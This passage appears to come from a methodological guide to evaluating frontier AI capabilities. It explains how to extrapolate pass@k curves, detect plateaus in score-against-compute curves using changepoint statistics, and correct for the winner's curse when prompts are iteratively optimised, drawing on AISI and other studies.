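A claim that a pass@k curve has plateaued should include the sampling setup, because the way a model chooses its words affects how much its runs differ. In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in flexible order instead of writing from left to right. Filling in the words the model is most certain of first improves pass@1, but pass@k soon levels off because the runs explore few different solutions. Choosing positions at random gives weaker single answers but more variety. In one worked case, requiring 95% certainty leaves the equivalent of barely two possible words at each step. A hundred such runs may all make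 the same mistake, so the curve can flatten even when the model could solve more tasks with another sampling method.

### Forecasting beyond the last run

Attackers may be able to make far more runs than the evaluator, so several researchers have tried to extrapolate the pass@k curve to larger k. An older method fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues object that it treats related points as independent and equally noisy, and can forecast success rates above 100%. They instead model success rates across tasks with a Beta distribution, choosing the parameters α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. The forecast share of tasks still unsolved after k runs is the average of (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution, where p is a task's success rate on a single run.

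They also give each new run to one of the tasks with the fewest successes so far, because pass@1,000 is almost the same whether the model solves a task 25% or 75% of the time.

Their tests used mathematics problems, programming tasks and attempts to get past a model's safeguards, with 10,000 recorded runs per task. They fitted each method to a small part of the data and compared its forecasts for k up to 1,000 with the results from all the runs. Their method was the most accurate across models and data sets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'. In a simulation with 64 tasks, 256 runs in total and k = 1,000, its typical error was about a quarter of a point, compared with 17 points for an earlier way of fitting a Beta distribution. But the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution, so the data matched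 the model's assumption exactly.

The method is least reliable for predicting whether the curve will stop rising. A Beta distribution gives no weight to a success rate of exactly zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% as k grows. In another simulation, the model's attempts succeeded 30% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the others. The true curve levels off at 50%, but a fit to equal numbers of runs per task forecast too high a value because it could not distinguish impossible tasks from difficult ones. Giving more runs to the hard tasks greatly reduced the error. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a distribution that sets some tasks' success rates to exactly zero, but with a limited number of runs, such tasks are hard to distinguish from ones with very low success rates.

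Suppose the model's success rate on each of the 12 unsolved tasks in the running example is 0.2%. The chance of seeing no successes in 20 runs per task is then 62%, compared with 98% if the rate is 0.01%. The observed failures are unsurprising either way. But with 1,000 further runs per task, the model would solve about ten of the 12 tasks at the higher rate, raising pass@k by about 26 points. At the lower rate, it would solve only about one, raising pass@k by about 3 points. Success rates between roughly 1/k and 1/m cause most of the difficulty, because they are too low to show up reliably in m runs but high enough to affect pass@k substantially.

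Singh and Singh prove that adding more tasks cannot solve this problem in general. Suppose an evaluator runs thousands of tasks once each and the model solves half. The model may have a 50% chance on every task, in which case pass@2 is 75%, or it may always solve half of the tasks and never the others, in which case pass@2 is 50%. A second run per task would determine pass@2 but leave pass@3 ambiguous. With m runs per task, the success counts determine pass@k up to k = m. For larger k, they are usually consistent with a range of values.

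To see how wide the range is in practice, Singh and Singh used the 10,000-run data to calculate what 16 or 64 runs per task would have revealed, given an unlimited supply of similar tasks. The table shows the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 runs.

| Model and tasks | From 10,000 runs | Range allowed by 16 runs | Range allowed by 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, competition mathematics | 6.7% | 0.1–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
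| Llama-3-70B, competition mathematics | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, school mathematics | 0.2% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, programming contests | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

They emphasise ratios, which range from 1.5 for the programming contests to more than 2,600 for the larger model on competition mathematics. An evaluator whose margin is in points would rank the ranges differently. The programming range is the widest of the four at 27 points, while the ratio of 2,600 corresponds to less than 8 points. The narrow ranges for 64 runs are encouraging, but they leave out the noise from having a limited number of tasks. A cruder interval that includes this noise but counts only the unsolved tasks typically runs from almost 0% to 90% with 140 programming tasks and 16 runs each.

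A fitted distribution can still be useful if the evaluator treats it as an assumption. Singh and Singh fitted the Beta model to the results expected from 64 runs, and its forecasts for 1,000 runs were off by about 2, 1, 0.2 and 4 points, in the order of the table, all within a 5-point margin. The error on school mathematics was small in points, but the model forecast only about one two-hundredth of the true share of unsolved tasks, in effect missing the one very hard problem.

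### When one success is enough

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends abandoning pass@k because it is noisy and often ranks models inconsistently. The paper's alternative assumes that, before any runs, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely on each task. After c successes in m runs, it estimates the task's success rate as (c + 1)/(m + 2), then averages these estimates over tasks to get a score. A simple formula gives the score's uncertainty, which is never zero, even when the model fails every run. The method also works for answers with partial credit.

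They tested it by ranking 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 runs per problem, and counting how many runs it took for the ranking to settle. On one set, their method took 44 runs on average, and the best version of pass@k took about 70. On another, their method took 27 and pass@k took 49. On a third, AIME 2025, neither method's ranking reliably settled within 80 runs.

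This comparison favours their method, because the reference ranking was the average success rate over all 80 runs. With equal starting assumptions for every task, their score always ranks models in the same order as the average success rate, so they measured how quickly each method reproduces a pass@1 ranking. That is the right test for somebody who wants a dependable assistant. Suppose, though, that one setup always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, while another solves each task on 5% of tries. The first setup's pass@1 and pass@100 are both 50%, while the second's rises from 5% at pass@1 to over 99% at pass@100. An attacker with 100 tries at each task and a way to recognise success would choose the second, even though its average success rate is far lower.

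*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite claim about noise and uses pass@k to get steadier scores during training. Switching from a single answer to pass@16 made scores rise more consistently as training went on in 8 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The paper's approximate formula helps explain the disagreement. For one task, the standard error of pass@k is about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that of pass@1 from the same runs, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For k = 16, this means less noise on tasks the model solves more than about 17% of the time and more on harder ones, about 14 times as much on a task it solves 1% of the time. A small real change in p is multiplied by the same factor, so the signal grows or shrinks along with the noise. A high k mainly gives hard tasks more influence on the score and easy tasks almost none.

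One of the two scores can therefore level off while the other is still rising. Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model before and after further training on five kinds of business task. The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the task type. At pass@5 the overall difference was no longer significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes. A new prompt could have the same effect, in which case it would help a user with one try but hardly help an attacker with twenty.

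The equal starting assumptions are also a problem when the score itself matters and not just the ranking. With 60 successes in 200 runs on 40 tasks, the Bayesian estimate is (60 + 40)/(200 + 80), or 36%, because the method moves every task's estimate towards 50%. The measured 30% does not have this bias. The effect is even greater on unsolved tasks. After 20 failures, the same assumption implies an 83% chance that the model will solve the task within another 100 runs, which would be far too optimistic for the programming tasks that Llama-3-70B never solved in 10,000 runs. Results from similar tasks would be a better starting point, and Hariri and colleagues' method allows them to be included, but the estimate for a task with no successes would still depend heavily on that starting point.

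When one success is enough, the evaluator can set k to the number of tries a realistic attacker could make, then run each task well over k times, because the estimate is unstable when k is close to m. If that costs too much, Singh and Singh advise keeping the measured part of the curve separate from any forecast and stating the forecast's assumptions. The evaluator can also report how many tasks the model solved exactly once and how many it never solved, so readers can judge how much the curve might still rise.

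## Finding where a score-against-compute curve flattens

An evaluator can let each run use more tokens, instead of starting more runs, and plot the score against the token budget. The curve usually rises steeply at first and then more slowly. Evaluators put the budget on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling has the same width, because a million extra tokens matter far more to a run that has used one million than to one that has used fifty million. If they find a budget above which the curve is flat, they can cap their runs there with almost no loss in score.

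A small number of *late solves*, successes that come only in the last part of the budget (for example, its second half), can determine whether the curve ends in a plateau or is still rising.

### Successes that take tens of millions of tokens

Low token caps used to miss little, because models lost track of long tasks and soon stopped gaining from extra tokens. To see whether this still held, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks, with limits of 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The larger budgets helped both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so a 10-million-token cap would have missed those successes.

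The success rates AISI measured rose by roughly the same number of points with each doubling of the token budget. Such a curve has no plateau, but it seems to flatten on a linear axis because the step from 25 to 50 million tokens is 25 times as wide as the step from 1 to 2 million and only about as high. AISI also warns that its samples were large enough to show that the budget matters but too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and that its "curves and plateaus could shift with larger sample sizes".

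In later work, AISI found a likely reason for the steady rise. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task grew with the time a skilled person would need. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens, one-hour tasks took millions, and week-long tasks took billions. Each increase in the budget therefore lets agents solve slightly longer tasks. The scatter around this trend is large, but the trend suggests that a gap in task lengths could flatten the curve. If a task set contains many one-hour tasks, a few week-long ones and nothing in between, the curve may stay flat from millions of tokens to billions, even for a model that could do a day's work. The evaluator should check that the set includes tasks that might need the budgets in the flat stretch.

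### Seven benchmarks and a plateau rule

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI, is the most systematic study of where these curves flatten. It covers six models on five main benchmarks, plus earlier AISI results on two sets of cyber tasks, for a total of 12 models. On the main benchmarks, each model had five runs per task in each of two conditions and could submit many answers within a run. In one condition the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other it learned only that the answer had been saved.

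Each run gets credit for its best answer from the moment the model first submits it, so the curve can never fall. The curve therefore shows the results available to someone who can recognise a correct answer when it appears. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last answer counted.

To decide whether a curve was still rising at the cap, they measured its growth over the last doubling of the budget and converted it to points per tenfold increase:

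growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap)/log₁₀ 2

They count anything below 1 point per tenfold increase as weak remaining growth. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. By this rule, the curves looked like this:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tokens per run | Curves at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 10 million | All six models still rising |
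| Cyber CTFs (separate hacking challenges) | 71 | 50 million | All ten still rising |
| The Last Ones (a simulated attack on a company network) | 1 | 100 million | Three of five still rising |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | Two oldest models flat, newer ones mostly rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 5 million | Five of six flat without feedback, four of six with it |
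| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 30 million | Mixed, with no clear pattern |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 10 million | All six flat, within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens |

A score-against-compute curve can flatten for different reasons, even on one benchmark. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, the oldest and the newest model both levelled off. The oldest had probably reached the limit of its abilities, while the newest had completed most of the steps. A turn cap or missing feedback can also flatten a curve, and McFadyen and colleagues stress that their plateaus apply to their own test protocol.

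The paper calls its 1-point threshold a descriptive convention, so it is not a statistical test. The paper also plots the budget at which each curve flattened, but doesn't explain how that budget was located. Its appendix refers back to the section with the rule, but that rule only measures growth at the cap.

### How much depends on one late solve

On FrontierMath, 12 tasks with five runs each give 60 runs per model and condition. A single late solve raises the score by 1/60, or 1.7 points, which is a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. One lucky run is therefore enough to stop a curve from counting as flat. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and 500 runs, one late solve adds 0.2 points, or 0.7 per tenfold increase, and the curve still counts as flat, but with two late solves it no longer does.

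With few runs, a lack of late solves is weak evidence of a plateau. The bound for tasks that no run has solved also applies here. If none of 60 runs succeeds in the second half of the budget, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs that do so is 4.9%.

| Runs | Growth per tenfold with one late solve | Upper limit on growth with none |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.5 points | 16 points |
| 200 | 1.7 points | 4.9 points |
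| 500 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |

To rule out growth of 1 point per tenfold increase in compute, an evaluator would need about 1,000 independent runs without a late solve. These limits describe the average over the tasks in the test. A claim about similar tasks outside the test would require more runs, because runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

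If a model's true growth on FrontierMath were 5 points per tenfold, there would be about a 40% chance that its 60 runs contained no late solve. With six models in two conditions, about five of the 12 curves would look flat even if all were rising at that rate. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that individual tasks can sway their FrontierMath results. On The Last Ones, each model had only five runs at a single task, and one more step in one run would lift the growth above the threshold.

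The mixed results on SWE-Bench Pro may also be largely due to chance. Raising the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens added 0.27 points on average, or almost exactly 1 point per tenfold increase. This is so close to the threshold that one or two late solves decide how the rule classifies a model. Opus 4.5 was above the threshold only without feedback, while its successor, Opus 4.6, was above it only with feedback. The TerminalBench results are much clearer, with an average gain between 7.3 and 10 million tokens equivalent to about 9 points per tenfold increase.

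For many decisions, 1 point per tenfold is stricter than necessary, and the evaluator can derive a threshold from the margin instead. With a margin of 5 points and attackers who might use ten times the tested budget, growth matters if it exceeds 5 points per tenfold, or 1.5 points per doubling. The 200 runs of the running example are just enough to rule out growth that fast if none of them succeeds in the second half of the budget. If one run does, the upper limit rises to nearly 8 points per tenfold. Either limit applies to larger budgets only if growth does not speed up again beyond the cap.

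On a small test, scores can also appear to have stopped rising when the results are too noisy to tell. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines agents that train other language models further to improve them. On school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On the much harder AIME 2025 competition, about 14 million extra tokens brought one more correct answer, which was within the noise of the evaluation. The paper concludes that extra compute has a clear ceiling on hard tasks, and it gives a plausible explanation: the agents spent the tokens refining their first strategy and did not look for a better one. But on a competition with 30 problems or fewer, one problem is worth at least 3 points, so the result is compatible with no growth and also with growth that many evaluators would care about.

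### One long run or separate runs at each budget

McFadyen and colleagues let each run continue to the cap and record when it first succeeds, so one set of runs supplies the whole curve. An evaluator can also start fresh runs at each budget. METR (2026) notes that the two methods are comparable only if the model works the same way whatever budget it expects. An agent told it has 50 million tokens may explore for longer at the start than one told it has 5 million. Its score after 5 million tokens would understate what it could do under a 5-million cap, and some of its late solves would be late because it started slowly. METR recommends telling the agent its budget, though it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

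Separate runs represent each budget more faithfully, but they make a plateau harder to establish. Suppose the evaluator in the running example starts 200 fresh runs at each budget, and the score rises from 20% at 2.5 million tokens to 25% at 5 million and 30% at 10 million, then stays at 30% at 20 million. The standard error of the difference between two budgets is 3.5 points, as it was for two prompts, so the upper limit on the gain from the last doubling is 1.645 × 3.5, or 5.8 points. The curve may have flattened, or it may still be rising by 5 points per doubling, in which case a measured gain of zero or less would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

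The evaluator then tests 40 million tokens and gets 30% again. Growth at 5 points per doubling would have added 10 points since 10 million tokens. The upper limit on the gain is still 5.8 points, because the comparison again involves only two scores, so growth has slowed. It may not have stopped, because the limit still allows up to 2.9 points per doubling.

The score at 20 million tokens doesn't affect this conclusion, because the middle of three equally spaced points has no effect on the slope of a straight line fitted through them. An evaluator therefore learns more about growth from runs at widely separated budgets than from runs at neighbouring ones.

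Stopping at the first doubling of compute that brings no measured gain is risky. If the true score rises by 5 points at each of six doublings, at least one will still show no gain or a loss about 39% of the time.

Continuing the same runs avoids most of this noise, because both scores include the same early successes and luck in those runs cancels out. If the 200 runs at 10 million tokens continue to 20 million, growth of 5 points would produce about ten new successes, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 10,000. One flat doubling is then enough to rule out growth at that rate. This method also uses fewer tokens than starting new runs for each budget, since a run of 40 million tokens passes through 10 and 20 million on the way. A sensible compromise is to draw the curve from long runs and check one or two smaller budgets with new runs in which the model is told its token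 limit.

### Looking for a bend

Statisticians have many methods for finding a *changepoint*, the place in a series of measurements where its behaviour changes. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, explain the basic ones. For scores from separate runs, the natural choice is a two-segment regression:

1. Put the budgets on a logarithmic axis and fit one straight line to the scores.
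2. For each budget where the curve might bend, fit two lines that meet there.
3. Measure how much closer the two lines come to the scores than the single line does.
4. Take the budget with the largest improvement as the candidate bend.
5. Simulate many straight-line curves with the same noise, find the largest improvement in each, and accept the bend only if its improvement is larger than 95% of those.

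The simulation is necessary because the evaluator has picked the best of many possible bends, and a threshold meant for a single bend chosen in advance would produce too many false alarms.

The method assumes one sharp bend, but real curves may have none. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Solutions kept improving throughout, but the gain per tenfold increase in tokens declined gradually after an early peak. If a curve bends evenly, the best-fitting break is in the middle of the tested range on a log scale. That is 1 million tokens for a test from 100,000 to 10 million, and about 3 million for a test that continues to 100 million. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show a related failure in a series whose slope changed at points 400 and 600, where a search for a single change put it at 500.

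*When Agents Slow Down* offers a more useful reference point for gradual curves, the last budget at which extending a session and starting independent ones yield equal gains. Beyond that budget, extra tokens help more in new sessions than in the old one. An evaluator can use this to decide how to spend the next tokens even if the curve never becomes flat.

### Why cumulative curves need increments

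Changepoint methods usually assume that each measurement has its own independent noise. A cumulative curve violates this badly. Suppose the 60 successes of the running example came over eight doublings, from about 40,000 tokens to 10 million, and that each doubling brought this many:

9, 11, 8, 10, 9, 10, 2, 1

The score at 5 million tokens is based on 59 successes, and the score at 10 million is based on the same 59 plus one more. If the whole test were repeated many times, the two scores would have a correlation of about 0.99. An unusually lucky start would raise every later point, so the curve looks smooth even when it comes from only a few runs.

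Dependence between neighbouring values causes false changepoints in two ways. First, random drift can look like a real change, so the threshold should be higher. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz calculate that it should be about 4.4 times as high as for independent values when the correlation between neighbours is 0.9 and fades steadily with distance. Second, analysts often estimate the noise from the differences between neighbouring values, which are small when the values are correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, this gives only about a third of the true noise, which lowers a threshold that was already too low.

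When the same runs are scored at every budget, the evaluator should analyse the *increments*, the new successes in each doubling of the budget. Each run can succeed for the first time only once, so it contributes to at most one increment, and the increments are close to independent. When each budget has its own separate runs, the evaluator should analyse the scores themselves, which are already independent. Subtracting them would make neighbouring differences correlated, because they would share a score.

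The CUSUM method looks for a change in the average increment. It splits the series after every position in turn, compares the averages on the two sides, and gives more weight to splits with plenty of data on both sides. For a split after the first j of J increments, the statistic is

C = √(j(J − j)/J) × |average before − average after|

In the example, the best split comes after the sixth doubling. The average increment is 9.5 before it and 1.5 after it, so C is √(6 × 2/8) × 8, or 9.8. If nothing had changed, the increments would average 7.5 with a standard deviation of about √7.5, or 2.7. C is 3.6 standard deviations, which is above the threshold of 2.7 for seven possible splits, so the slowdown is unlikely to be due to chance.

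When late solves are rare, a version of the test designed for counts is better. In one simulation by Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz with very low counts, that version detected the change in 50% of data sets. The ordinary test detected it in 20%, even after a transformation meant to make the counts roughly normally distributed.

A real change near the end of a series is harder to detect because little data follows it, and false alarms also cluster near the ends. A detected change tends to look larger than it is, because the method chooses the split that makes it look largest. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated a change that the test caught only half the time, and the average estimate of its size was 62% too high.

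A curve that has bent may still be rising. In the example, the last two doublings of compute brought three new successes, so the upper limit on the true rate is about 3.9 successes per doubling. With 200 runs, that is 1.9 percentage points per doubling, or 6.4 per tenfold increase. The evaluator has good evidence that growth slowed but cannot rule out growth above a margin of 5 points per tenfold increase.

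### Updating after every doubling

An evaluator may want to update the analysis as the budget rises. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that keeps a probability for every possible length of time since the last change. When a new measurement arrives, the method weights each probability by how well that length predicted the measurement. It then splits each result between "no change" and "a change has just happened", using an assumed frequency of changes, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

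This method also needs increments, because it requires the measurements within each stretch between changes to be independent. In one example, Adams and MacKay plot the cumulative number of British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962, but they model the weekly rate, which is the slope of the cumulative curve.

In the running example, assume a 1 in 10 chance that the rate changes before each doubling, and that the new rate could be almost anything around ten successes or fewer. If we ignore possible earlier changes, the two successes in the seventh doubling raise the probability of a change to about 62%, and the eighth doubling raises it to 99%. With an assumed chance of 1 in 100, the figures are 13% and 92%. It therefore takes a second slow doubling before the conclusion depends more on the data than on the assumed chance.

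### Comparing a rise with a rise that ends

Another approach fits two models to the whole curve, one that keeps rising and one that rises and then stays flat. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores each model on how closely it fits and adds a penalty for complexity. For J points it is

BIC = J × ln(RSS/J) + (number of parameters) × ln J

where RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the fitted curve. The model with the lower BIC wins.

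Sielinski (2026), in *From Stochastic to Stable*, built a plateau detector on this idea. Sielinski, who works for a company that measures which websites AI search engines cite, wanted to know when a ranking of those sites had settled. The detector has five steps:

1. After each new response, calculate the correlation between the current ranking and a slightly earlier one.
2. For each possible breakpoint, fit a curve that never falls to the correlations before it and a constant to those after it.
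3. Keep the best breakpoint only if its BIC is lower than that of a curve that never falls over the whole series.
4. Check that a constant fits the part after the breakpoint better than a sloping line, after correcting for dependence between neighbouring values.
5. Declare a plateau once the flat part is at least 15 values long.

An evaluator cannot apply this method directly to a cumulative success curve. Such a curve never falls, so the never-falling fit in step 3 passes through every point, which makes the distance zero and leaves the BIC without a finite value. The evaluator can instead fit a straight line to the rising part, or work with increments or separate runs.

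The curve also has too few points. The detector needs 30 values, but there are only about ten doublings from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Reading the curve at more budgets adds points but no successes, so the extra points carry little new information. Sielinski's correction in step 4 replaces the number of values J with J(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between neighbours, so 100 readings with a correlation of 0.9 count as about five.

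BIC alone also does not protect against correlated errors. In a simulation in *Two-stage data segmentation permitting multiscale change points, heavy tails and dependence* (2019), neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.9, and one method that relied on BIC tended to find too many changepoints. The set with many false changepoints had the lowest BIC.

When scores are few or noisy, BIC tends to favour a plateau, because a flat line has one parameter fewer than a sloping one. With ten independent scores, BIC selects the sloping line only if the slope is at least roughly 1.5 standard errors from zero. Selecting the flat line can therefore mean only that the data were too weak to show a slope, much like a non-significant difference between two prompts, so the evaluator still needs an upper limit on the growth. Sielinski handles a similar problem with a second requirement, because a ranking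 can stop changing and still be too imprecise to separate the sites in it.

### Resampling whole tasks

Whichever method the evaluator uses, resampling can show how much the result depends on a few tasks. The evaluator resamples whole tasks, as when computing an interval on the score, but keeps each run's full token history, so each resample produces a new curve. A thousand curves give a range for the growth over the last doubling of compute or for the position of the bend. Resampling whole tasks preserves the dependence between runs of the same task and between points on the same curve. Sielinski resamples whole search queries for the same reason.

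If only one task in a 12-task set is solved late, about 35% of the resamples will omit that task and show a plateau. The rest will show growth, so neither conclusion is worth reporting. If no task is solved late, every resample will be flat, and the evaluator has to rely on the upper limits given earlier.

### Minimum informative budgets

AISI wants to establish *minimum informative budgets*, and it tests for them by checking whether a model's reach still grows when its runs get more compute. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, *reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its runs, which excludes single lucky successes. Reach also suits decisions about danger because it shows when a model starts to solve harder tasks, even if the average score barely moves.

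Reach can level off too early, though, with only five runs per task. If a larger budget lifts the success rate on a task from zero to 20%, the model has only a 26% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs. About three out of four such tasks would not count, although an attacker with 20 tries at any one of them would almost certainly solve it. To find a budget at which reach has really stopped rising, the evaluator needs to run the hardest tasks more times and test well above that budget.

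Irregular proposes a different guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to solve anything, falls as successes appear, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already failed. The score may still be rising at the budget where cost per success is lowest. For example, if every run uses its whole budget, a 30% score at 10 million tokens takes 33 million tokens per success, and a 35% score at 20 million takes 57 million, so choosing the budget with the lower cost per success would miss a 5-point gain.

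A minimum informative budget also goes out of date. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off while the newer ones mostly kept improving. On AISI's cyber tasks, the best models could complete 80% of the time tasks that take a human about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours when given 50 million. An evaluator who reuses last year's cap may therefore stop the test while newer models are still improving.

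## How the best score so far hides later gains

An evaluator who tries one prompt or scaffold after another usually tracks the *record*, the best score measured so far, and expects every new attempt to beat it. The record can never fall, and noise alone will make it rise quickly at first and then flatten.

### A record made of luck

Suppose the evaluator tries eight setups on the 40 tasks, with five runs per task, and every setup has a true score of 30%. The measured scores scatter around 30% with a standard error of 2.45 points, and the best score so far comes from whichever setup had the largest upward error.

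With two setups, the excess is easy to work out. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. If the noise is independent and roughly normal, two equally good setups differ by 1.13 standard errors on average, so their record lies on average 0.56 standard errors above the true score. *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives this result for randomised experiments and shows that the excess shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With more setups the factor grows, but ever more slowly:

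| Equally good setups tried | Excess in standard errors | Expected record | Chance that the next one beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 31.4% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 32.5% | 20% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 33.5% | 11% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 34.3% | 6% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 35.5% | 2% |

The highest score among 16 equally good setups is as likely to come from the first eight as from the last eight, so there is a 50% chance that the last eight bring no new record. A plot of the best score so far then looks as if the early changes helped and the later ones did not, although none of them made any difference.

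Statisticians call this overstatement the *winner's curse*. A score picked for being high is too high on average, even though each score is unbiased on its own.

The winner's curse is milder when setups differ in true accuracy, because the top score then often belongs to a better setup. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured it for eight configurations of one 7-billion-parameter model, which differed in temperature, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. They knew each configuration's accuracy on 4,000 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, so they could repeatedly draw 64 of those questions, pick the winner and compare its score with the known accuracies. On average, the winning score was 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration, and the winner's true accuracy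 was 0.4 points below that of the best. When they instead split the 64 questions among the configurations, eight each, the excess rose to 18.9 points. Each score then rested on fewer answers, and the configurations no longer answered the same questions.

### A better setup against a lucky record

Suppose the ninth setup in the example has a true score of 34%. If the evaluator compares it with a freshly measured 30% setup, the expected gain is 4 points, and a one-sided 5% test detects it about 31% of the time. If the evaluator instead uses the record of 33.5%, the expected gain is half a point and the chance of passing the same test drops to between 3% and 4%, below the 5% false alarm rate of a fair comparison.

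Comparing against the best score so far also makes the upper limit on the gain unreliable, and a plateau claim depends on that limit. With a margin of 5 points, an evaluator using a fresh comparison would wrongly rule out a real 5-point gain 5% of the time. Comparing against the best score from eight equal setups raises that error rate to about 22%.

### Records in self-improving prompts

The most detailed evidence on such series comes from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), which studied Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. A program scored these on the same small selection set in every round and kept the best version if it beat the current one, a rule called *greedy acceptance*. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC),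 sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). To measure each series' real gain, Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 *held-out* questions, which the program never used for selection.

Their model splits a measured gain into the true gain, an error that all versions in a round share because they face the same opponent and questions, and an error of each version's own. On fresh data the shared error averages zero. If the true gains have standard deviation s, the individual errors have standard deviation e, and κ is the factor from the table above, the best of the new versions overstates its gain on average by

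κ × e²/√(s² + e²)

When all versions are equally good, as in the running example, s is zero and the formula reduces to κ × e. If the eight setups in that example instead had true scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the overstatement would fall from 3.5 to 2.2 points.

For changes accepted in the first round, before anything had been selected on the selection questions, the statistical model's predictions were accurate on average. After adjusting for the program keeping only versions with a measured gain, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 selection questions and 3.8 points with 64. The observed overstatements were 9.1 and 3.2 points. However, predictions for individual combinations of model and task were off by as much as 6 points.

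The main study was pre-registered, with eight series of 20 rounds for each of four combinations of model and task. The final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC, but not on GSM8K. On TREC, the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points.

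Late-stage elicitation looks more like another of their experiments, in which a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an already competent instruction. With 16 selection questions from TREC, the average reported gain was 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 questions, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the real gain was 4.6. When the prompt optimiser GEPA started from a strong program with 16 validation questions, the reported gain was 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points respectively.

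### Does a lucky record lock in?

When luck inflates the best score so far, every later attempt has to beat that inflated score to register as a gain. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism *lock-in*, and their data support part of it.

The luck accumulates over the rounds. With 16 selection questions, the current instruction's score was too high by 7.6 points in the first three rounds and by 13.6 in the last ten, not counting any error in the starting instruction's score. The measured gains from later accepted changes were too high by only 5.2 points, whereas the model for fresh data predicted 9.7. An inflated current score would have this effect, because it makes every measured gain smaller.

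It is much less clear whether lock-in made the series miss any real improvements. In series with 256 selection questions, the share of new versions that beat the current one on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the last ten. On the held-out questions, 16% of the late versions were still better, which suggests that the program missed many of them, but nearly all of those were better by less than 1.8 points, which is within one standard error of zero. The share that was better by more than 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost as steeply as the share that won on the selection set. Good rewrites had mostly become rare, so much of the flattening was probably real.

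Lock-in may be stronger in agent evaluations than in Hu and Tang's experiments. Their models always chose the most likely token, and the program stored each answer, so the luck came almost entirely from which questions were in the selection set. A rewrite that answers most questions as its predecessor did shares much of that luck. In the running example, the luck comes from run noise, and a new setup gets new runs, so none of the earlier luck carries over. Hu and Tang did not test agents, so this is a prediction.

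### Stricter acceptance rules

None of the three stricter tests that Hu and Tang tried in the pre-registered study did better than greedy acceptance over whole series, although a stricter test should keep some of the luck out of the best score so far. With 16 selection questions, a threshold calibrated on pilot runs ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 0.1. Choosing a version on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. McNemar's test at the 5% level did worst on TREC, by 7 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger.

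The calibrated threshold beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision for single decisions on fresh questions, mainly by accepting changes 8% of the time instead of 44%. Over a whole series on reused questions, accepting fewer changes brought no benefit, perhaps because lock-in already reduces how often greedy acceptance accepts a change.

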